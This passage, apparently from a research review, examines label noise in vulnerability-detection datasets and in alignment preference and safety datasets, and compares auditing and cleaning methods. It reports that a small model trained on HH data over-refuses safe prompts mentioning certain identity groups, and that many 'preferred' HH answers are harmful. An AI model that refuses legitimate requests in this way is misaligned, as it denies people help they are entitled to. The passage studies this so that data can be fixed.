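The most common reason for rejection was that the commit had only reformatted or moved code that was already vulnerable. The 36% does not measure label accuracy, because a commit that introduced the faulty code could still fail the last criterion. The criteria suit a small benchmark where every case must be sound, but applying them requires a person to study the project's history.

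### Keeping doubtful labels and marking them

Most of these methods either keep a label or drop it. Ouchebara and Dupont object that this makes every user accept the same compromise between accuracy and coverage. In VulSpot they instead give each "vulnerable" label one of three confidence tiers:

| Tier | Condition | Share of C/C++ labels | Share in all 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The commit changed only this function, or the CVE description names it | 81% | 61% |
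| Medium | The commit changed several files, but only this function in its file | 17% | 36% |
| Low | The commit changed several functions in the file, and its message names this one | 3% | 3% |

They also record why each function counts as secure. It may be the repaired version of a vulnerable function, an unchanged function from the same file, a function that the fix added, or a repaired function that a fix for another CVE later changed again. A separate flag marks functions that appear with conflicting labels.

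Users can then choose the labels that suit their purpose. For a test set they might accept only the high tier, which contains 1,260 of the 1,548 vulnerable C/C++ functions in VulSpot's main test split. For training they could keep everything but give doubtful labels less weight:

Σ *w*ᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The weighted loss is the usual training loss with a weight *w* for each label, for example 1 for the high tier, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for low. Choosing good weights requires knowing how accurate each tier is, which nobody has measured yet. The high tier uses almost the same rules as PrimeVul, so its accuracy is probably similar. There is no comparable evidence for the other two tiers.

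VulSpot also discards more than its developers' argument suggests. If a commit changes several functions in a file and neither the CVE description nor the commit message names any of them, VulSpot labels none of them vulnerable, even with low confidence. The argument also applies less to CleanVul, because users can choose their own threshold on its scores, which run from 0 to 4.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

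Another option is to leave the labels alone and let the training method find the suspicious ones. One such method is confident learning. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* used it to look for vulnerable files among those labelled non-vulnerable:

1. Divide the training data into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others and have it predict how likely each file is to be vulnerable, so that no model judges a file it has trained on.
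2. Average the predictions for the files labelled vulnerable.
3. Count the files labelled non-vulnerable whose prediction is above that average. This number, *n*, is the estimated number of wrong labels.
4. Select the *n* files labelled non-vulnerable whose predictions are furthest above the average for their own class.
5. Remove these files or change their labels to "vulnerable", then train the final model.

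Suppose the files labelled vulnerable have an average prediction of 0.6. If 30 files labelled non-vulnerable have predictions above 0.6, the method counts 30 labels as wrong and removes the 30 most suspicious files.

The study tested confident learning on 22 releases of Firefox, each with about 9,600 files. Two people spent about 100 hours checking reported vulnerabilities and searching for hidden ones, which developers had either reported later or fixed without announcing them. On average, a release had 20 reported vulnerabilities and 83 hidden ones. Only 4.1% of the files that confident learning flagged contained a hidden vulnerability, and it found 11% of the hidden vulnerabilities. Flagging files at random would have been right about 0.9% of the time, so the method did better than chance but was far too inaccurate to clean a dataset on its own.

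A two-stage method worked better. It treats the non-vulnerable files as unlabelled and first picks out those least similar to the known vulnerable files, which it assumes are safe. It then trains a classifier on these and the vulnerable files, and uses the classifier to label the rest. The table shows how well models trained with each method predicted vulnerable files in a later release:

| Training method | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
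|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.704 | 57.8% | 2.7% |
| Confident learning, suspicious files removed | 0.717 | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Confident learning, suspicious labels changed | 0.704 | 55.5% | 3.0% |
| Two-stage method | 0.773 | 66.5% | 3.0% |
| Hidden vulnerabilities labelled by hand | 0.886 | 73.0% | 10.0% |

The two-stage method closed a little over a third of the AUROC gap between the original labels and the hand-corrected ones. Confident learning made no significant difference.

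Systematic errors are a likely reason for the weak results. Confident learning assumes that a model's predictions will differ from the wrong labels, but a model trained on systematic errors learns to reproduce them. In the earlier example, 70% of a group of safe functions are wrongly labelled vulnerable. The model will give every function in the group a probability of about 0.7 of being vulnerable. If the average probability for functions labelled vulnerable is 0.6, the method will treat the 30% with correct "secure" labels as the errors.

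The errors in the Firefox data were also systematic. Hidden vulnerabilities were unusually common in the folders for media and for communication between processes. Use-after-free errors (the program uses memory it has already released) stayed hidden for 246 days on average, compared with 26 days for improper input validation. None of the methods picked up these patterns.

Other noise-tolerant methods treat the examples with the lowest training loss as correctly labelled, because models usually learn correct labels first. This fails when vulnerable code is rare, because a model learns the common class first. Correctly labelled vulnerable files then have a high loss, so these methods treat them as labelling errors.

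The two-stage method assumes that similar code has the same label and that the "vulnerable" labels are correct. The second assumption was reasonable for the Firefox data because people had checked those labels. Both assumptions are doubtful for a mined function dataset. A vulnerable function and its repaired version are almost identical but have opposite labels, and many of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul are wrong. The Firefox result is therefore weak evidence that the method would help with such data.

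### Comparing the accuracy figures

| Method | How it decides | Reported accuracy | Who measured it | What it discards | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | People read each change | 94% | Another team, 50 functions | 14,404 of 15,207 pairs | Perhaps half an hour per function |
| PrimeVul | Only function changed, or identified by the CVE description | 86% and 92% | Its makers, 50 functions per rule | Commits in which no function meets a rule | Very little computing |
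| CleanVul | Language model's score of at least 3 | 90.6% | Its makers, about 90 functions | 34,831 of 43,029 functions | Up to 43,029 model queries |
| TitanVul | Several language-model agents | 94% | Its makers | Pairs the agents reject | Many model queries |
| ARVO | Crash disappears at a commit | 89.4% (commits) | Its makers, 300 cases | Flaws that cause no reproducible crash | Four weeks on 192 cores |
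| VulValidate | Agent attacks both versions | 90% to 92% of confirmations supported | Its makers, 300 confirmations | 8,520 of 35,849 labels | USD 60,000 |
| VulContextBench | People study the project's history | Not measured | – | 196 of 307 commits | Manual work on every case |
| VulSpot | Rules assign a confidence tier | Not measured | – | Changed functions that fit no tier | Very little computing |
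| Confident learning | Model disagrees with the label | 4.1% of flagged files were vulnerable | Its testers, Firefox files | Flagged files, or none if it changes the labels | Several extra training runs |

Small differences in accuracy in this table could easily be due to chance. The figures for SVEN and PrimeVul, for example, are 47, 46 and 43 correct labels out of 50.

The percentages also measure different things. For SVEN and PrimeVul, a label is correct if the function contains the whole flaw. CleanVul judged whether the change to a function was part of a security fix. ARVO's figure is for commits, and VulValidate's is the share of decisions that reviewers judged to be supported by the evidence. A label that CleanVul counts as correct could therefore be wrong by PrimeVul's standard.

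Most of the figures come from the datasets' own creators. Measuring them all fairly would require one outside team to apply a single definition to a few hundred functions from each dataset.

### Cleaner data can be less typical

Filtering changes which flaws a dataset contains. PrimeVul's 6,968 vulnerable functions come from 6,827 commits, so nearly every commit supplies exactly one. In ARVO, by contrast, 37% of the distinct fixes change more than one file, although some of those files may contain only tests or documentation. A dataset restricted to single-function fixes has few flaws that arise from several functions interacting, which are probably harder to detect.

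Suppose 60% of real flaws have single-function fixes, and a detector finds 50% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its true recall is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. On a test set with only single-function fixes, its measured recall would be 50%, even if every label were correct.

Strict rules can also change the mix of projects in a dataset. The high tier contains 81% of all the vulnerable C/C++ labels in VulSpot, but only 67% in the version that limits the number of recent kernel flaws. Keeping only that tier would therefore increase the kernel's share of a dataset that is already mostly kernel code.

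Other methods have their own biases. Execution favours flaws that cause visible failures, and SafeCoder's filter favours flaws that CodeQL recognises. A language model that reads commit messages probably favours fixes that developers explained clearly. These gaps may be acceptable in training data, where developers can add examples from other sources. They are more serious in a test set, because the score then reflects only the flaws that passed the filter.

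### Who checks a model that checks the labels?

People still have to check a sample of the model's decisions, and that sample should include rejected labels as well as accepted ones. Checking only accepted labels shows how clean the dataset is, but not how many correct labels the filter lost. CleanVul drew its sample before filtering, so both can be estimated. The blind review by Zhang and Chen also covered both kinds of decision.

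Such checks take a lot of time. When accuracy is near 90%, a sample of 100 functions gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. Cutting that to three points takes about 380 functions, or roughly 190 hours at the pace of Risse and colleagues. But the required sample size hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so a large collection needs little checking time per label.

Human review is also an imperfect standard. Two people who judged the same changes for *CleanVul* reached a kappa of 0.681, so people also disagree on some of the changes the model appears to get wrong.

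The type of evidence matters as much as the number of reviewers. VulSifter outputs a score, so anyone who doubts it has to judge the function again. VulValidate saves its experiments, so another team can rerun the attack without the agent and see if the program fails. They still have to judge whether the labelled function caused the failure, but they do not have to trust the agent's account.

A second language model is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. For VulContextBench, Li, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 propose which parts of the code were needed to recognise each flaw. A human annotator reviewed every proposal and wrote the final answers. To test whether the chosen code was sufficient, they used GPT-5.5 again. It identified the flaw in 27% of attempts when it saw only the commit, and in 75% when it also saw the chosen code. This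 comparison shows that the chosen code helps a model that had helped choose it, but not whether it helps other models.

The same two models later ranked first and second among the seven that the benchmark tested, with a small lead over the next two. They may be the best at the task, but they may also have benefited from reference answers based partly on their own proposals. The team could test this by having people choose the relevant code for some of the cases without seeing any model's suggestions, then checking whether the ranking stays the same.

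## Which of these practices suit alignment datasets in general?

Developers use alignment datasets to train language models to be helpful and avoid causing harm. These datasets consist mostly of conversations, with labels from paid annotators or other models rather than from commit histories. They share several faults with mined vulnerability data, and some of the same remedies work. The main difference is that reasonable people may never agree on whether an answer is harmful, whereas a tool can show whether a program writes past the end of a buffer.

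The data comes in three main forms:

- Preference pairs contain two answers to the same request and a record of which one a person or a model preferred. The best known are in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs.
- Safety labels mark a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. BeaverTails, from Peking University, has more than 300,000 questions and answers labelled this way.
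- Refusal examples show a model declining a harmful request, or answering a harmless one that merely sounds dangerous.

Developers use preference pairs to train a reward model or to run direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Audits of Anthropic's dataset

For the harmless part of HH, annotators tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, then picked the more harmful of two answers. The dataset records the other answer as preferred. Anthropic deliberately did not define harm for the annotators.

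Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 10% of the preferred answers, about 4,200. The model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

A harmful answer can still be the less harmful of two, so these labels are not wrong in the usual sense. They cause problems when a developer treats "preferred" as "good". For example, DPO training often begins with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which teaches the model to imitate them, including the harmful ones. The audit is limited because only one person judged each answer. The team also did not read a matching sample of rejected answers, so the figures don't show how much better the preferred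 ones were.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, asked why HH labels are unreliable. Some are mistakes. In one pair, a user who has just discussed board games asks for other date ideas. The preferred answer returns to board games, and the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking. But where their own annotators disagreed, the usual causes were different thresholds for how bad something is (37%), different criteria (29%), and subjective questions or missing context (28%).

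The largest audit of HH used language models as judges. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched the whole training set in four steps:

1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Measure how probable the model Qwen3.5-9B considers the recorded choice, first alone and then after seeing one of the neighbours with its label. The difference is log *P*(choice | neighbour, pair) − log *P*(choice | pair).
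3. Average this difference over the neighbours, and flag the pairs whose average is unusually low or high compared with similar pairs.
4. Ask Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicts it most.

Gemini judged 32.4% of the 8,485 flagged pairs faulty, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs. The search found 3,873 faulty pairs, including faulty neighbours. If the 14.9% rate holds for the whole training set, there are about 24,000 faulty pairs, and the search found roughly one in six of them.

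The team also confirmed 191 errors in the test set, where a wrong label penalises a model for giving the better answer. Three aligned models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors. This supports the corrections, although language models may share biases. When Song and colleagues asked two other models to judge the same pairs, all three judges agreed on only 48% of them, and only 38 of the 191 errors had unanimous support.

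### Wrong labels in harmlessness datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for label errors in 11 datasets that label text as harmful or harmless. Their algorithm flags a text's label if the most similar texts mostly have a different label. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average. The rate ranged from 2.2% for the obscenity labels in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, to 15.1% for the harmless part of HH.

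For toxicity in Civil Comments, annotators re-examined 1,000 labels that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They rejected 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm detected 68.7% of the errors (415 of 604), but that figure holds only for this sample, in which half of the labels were flagged. The algorithm flagged 4.8% of the full dataset, so at the same error rates it would find only about 10% of all the errors.

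Even the 18.9% error rate among unflagged labels is questionable. The dataset records what share of raters called a comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% did. An annotator who judges the comment alone may disagree with the label only because their threshold is different.

### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the harm from wrong preferences. They needed labels they could treat as correct, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and took its scores as the truth. A much smaller model wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers reversed between 5% and 50% of the reward model's preferences. They then trained the small model with DPO and counted how often its new answers beat its old ones.

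Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise and did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Published estimates of noise in real preference data are mostly between 20% and 40%, so many datasets may be close to the range where added noise lowers the win rate most sharply.

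Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, including one that made errors more common when the two answers had similar scores. All three did about the same damage, but none favoured a particular topic or style. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a style bias by reversing HH labels to favour shorter answers. Once at least 20% of the labels were reversed, Dr.DPO, a method designed to tolerate noise, did worse than plain DPO, so systematic errors are evidently a problem for preference data too.

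Models also don't always learn the wrong labels they are trained on. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on HH, including the wrong labels, and its preferences then matched 71% of the clean labels but only 41% of the confirmed errors. The correct labels on similar pairs apparently outweighed the wrong ones. However, the team had used the same model to find the errors, which skews the sample towards labels it was unlikely to learn.

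### Seven practices and their evidence

A practice counts as tested in this table if someone applied it to alignment data and measured the effect. The case for the other practices rests on an analogy with code.

| Practice | Example in alignment data | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what unit the label describes | An answer that has the label of its whole conversation | Tested |
| Split by near-duplicate group | Conversations that differ only in the last answer | By analogy |
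| Test on minimal pairs | The same harmless question about different groups of people | Tested |
| Audit a sample from each group, without showing the old label | Flagged and unflagged labels | Sampling tested, hiding labels by analogy |
| Allow "undecided" | Two answers that are both harmful | Partly tested |
| Record confidence in each label | The share of judges who agree | Partly tested |
| Publish corrections and retrain | A corrected version of HH | Retraining tested, publishing by analogy |

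#### Inherited labels

A changed function inherits its label from a commit, and a conversation can likewise inherit its label from a preference pair. To turn HH pairs into safe-or-unsafe data, Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the preferred conversation harmless and the other harmful. But both might be harmful, and many pairs differ only in the last answer, so almost identical texts got opposite labels. They trained BERT, a small language model, on this data, and its accuracy was 49.7%, no better than guessing.

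After the algorithm changed some of the labels, BERT's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 63.2% on test examples whose old and new labels agreed. On the other three conversation datasets, the gain was about one point or less. The 15.1% rate of flagged labels therefore reflects this conversion more than the preferences Anthropic collected.

Annotators can make a similar mistake without any conversion. In one BeaverTails example, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the model replies that this is not legally possible. The label was "unsafe", perhaps because the annotator judged the question as well as the answer.

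#### Near-duplicates

If a developer separates HH pairs and randomly assigns the conversations to training and test sets, two that differ only in the last answer can end up in different sets. Keeping each pair together would prevent this, as it does for a function and its repaired version. None of the audits above measured how often this happens or how much it raises scores. The nearest evidence is the SecureCode audit, which found near-duplicates of training conversations in the test set.

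#### Minimal pairs

Testing a detector on a vulnerable function and its repaired version shows whether it reacts to the flaw or to irrelevant features. Chehbouni and colleagues applied the same idea to refusals. They took 50 prompts about discrimination from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, and inserted 50 different identity terms into each. GPT-2, a small, old model that they had trained on HH, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

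Identity terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of HH than in the helpful part, so a model may learn to associate them with danger. When the team removed every training example whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. Another model, Pythia, refused slightly more safe prompts after the removal. The test detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it can count a confused answer as a refusal.

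#### Auditing samples from each group

Zhu and colleagues included 1,000 unflagged comments in their check, which revealed errors the algorithm had missed. Song and colleagues' random pairs served the same purpose. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a set of preference pairs about the behaviour of AI agents. Two people independently chose the better option in each pair of a sample drawn from every category.

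Blind review, which was used to check VulValidate's decisions, should matter at least as much for judgements of harm as for vulnerability labels, because seeing the old label could easily sway a reviewer in a borderline case. None of these experiments compared reviewers who saw the old label with reviewers who did not.

#### An "undecided" class

When two answers both explain how to cheat in an exam, an annotator forced to choose one will do so more or less at random. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend adding the options "both are good" and "both are bad". They found these options useful in their own annotation but did not train a model on the results.

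An experiment with existing data gives indirect support. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had six reward models vote on each preference. If more than half favoured the rejected answer, they either removed the pair or reversed its label. They then trained Llama3-8B with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Doubtful pairs removed | Doubtful labels reversed |
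|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing doubtful pairs worked better than reversing their labels on every dataset. When Yeh and Li read 50 doubtful pairs from HelpSteer2, many had vague prompts that led to two poor answers, which reversing the label cannot fix. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because reward models both cleaned the data and scored the result. Removal also lowered the HelpSteer2 score for three of four other base models.

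Song and colleagues got good results from reversing labels, but they reversed only those that a check with Gemini had confirmed were backwards, and they deleted pairs in which both answers were faulty. The two results are compatible if reversal helps only when one answer is better than the other.

#### Confidence in each label

VulSpot uses fixed rules to assign its labels confidence tiers. For preferences, the obvious measure of confidence is how many judges agree, and agreement does seem to identify the more reliable corrections. Song and colleagues found that the aligned models disagreed with the human label in the HH test set 87% to 95% of the time when all three judges confirmed an error, and 73% to 83% of the time when one judge did. Gao and colleagues found that filtering by confidence helped against some kinds of noise, while stronger regularisation, which limits how far training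 can change the model, generally did not.

Filtering out the least certain labels is a more serious problem in a safety dataset than in a code dataset, because in a safety dataset those labels often concern questions on which people's values differ. A model trained without them learns nothing about those questions.

#### Corrections and retraining

When Song and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-9B on a corrected version of HH, its accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. Deleting every flagged pair instead, without using Gemini, gave 68.79%. The small gain is unsurprising if the search found only a sixth of the errors.

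They also report a gain of 3.5 points on 142 test pairs whose labels they had reversed, but that is only five pairs. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. They repeated the last part of the training five times, and every run on corrected data beat every run on the original data on these pairs.

Cleaning can remove unusual examples, as it does with vulnerability data. A rare question has no close neighbours, so its apparent contradictions may only reflect a change of topic. Song and colleagues exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion, and only 39 confirmed errors stayed in the dataset as a result.

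The case for publishing corrections is that many developers use the same data. By 2024, they had trained more than 200 models on HH. A shared list of corrections would let them retrain without repeating the audit, though the experiments above measure only the effect of retraining, not the benefit of sharing the list.

### Harm has no crash detector

Few questions about harm can be settled by a test like the one that confirmed the zstd overflow, but some parts of an answer can still be checked. Song and colleagues' judge found invented citations and wrong calendar dates in answers that people had given the top score for helpfulness. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared recorded preferences with the scores of an independent reward model and found fewer conflicts for code than for general conversation, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easy to see.

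Expert judgment can't replace a crash detector either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes specialists' disagreements about the safety of AI answers on mental health to different professional frameworks and norms. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators often disagree even about which of two refusals is better.

When people disagree about whether an example is harmful, they often disagree about the definition of harm. Auditors of vulnerability labels also disagree about definitions, but once they choose one, they can settle many cases by running the program.

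Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, which calls for better training. The instructions may be unclear, in which case the developer should rewrite them. Or annotators may have different values, and then the developer has to decide whose views the model should follow.

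To separate these causes, the team studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". They then compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions did not make this clear. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the model replied kindly before changing the subject, millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

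A majority vote hides all of these differences. The rules describe patterns in the ratings and do not prove what a rater was thinking, but a developer can use them to choose which conversations to discuss. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters' moral values and individual habits predicted their safety labels better than broad demographic groups did.

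### A pair that splits annotators 60 to 40

Suppose a user claims the Earth is flat. Answer A corrects the claim, and answer B kindly changes the subject. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B.

The developer can treat the 40 votes as noise. *ROPO* (2024), which presents a noise-tolerant training method, assumes that each pair has one correct label and that every recorded label is wrong with the same probability. If that probability is 40% and the annotators err independently, a lead of 20 votes puts the odds that A is correct at (0.6 ÷ 0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The developer can then store "A is better" with near certainty and discard the votes.

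The other way is to treat the split as a measurement. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. It assumes that the probability of preferring A depends only on the difference in reward, *g*:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*g*)

A 60% preference corresponds to *g* = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The choice of label changes what the reward model learns:

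| Reward difference *g* | Predicted preference for A | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.25 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so this pair pushes the reward model towards treating A as far better. With the split, the loss is lowest at a difference of 0.41. Training on the 100 votes as separate examples has the same minimum, so no special training method is necessary.

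But one number can't show why people disagreed. A 60 to 40 split could mean that everyone slightly prefers A and could have gone either way, or that there are two groups, with 54 of 60 people in the first preferring A and 34 of 40 in the second preferring B. In the second case, a model that always gives answer A would satisfy 60 people, while one that adapts to the group would satisfy 88. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research on subjective classification tasks in which models of individual annotators recovered minority views that a majority vote had removed. Results on those tasks don't establish whether the same approach produces a safer assistant.

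Some of the 40 votes could also be ordinary mistakes. HH annotators had to pick the more harmful answer, which is easy to reverse by accident. If 25 of the 40 votes were reversed this way, removing them would leave 60 to 15, a preference of 80% and a reward difference of 1.39.

A developer could investigate why labelers disagree by asking the same people again, once with the original instructions and once with clearer ones. Answers that change at random suggest noise, and answers that change only under the clearer instructions suggest that the labelers misunderstood the original ones. If people still disagree in the same way, they probably have different values or standards.

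The developer must then decide how much disagreement to accept. An answer that 40% of raters call harmful counts as safe under a majority vote but as harmful under the 30% threshold that Zhu and colleagues used for toxic comments.
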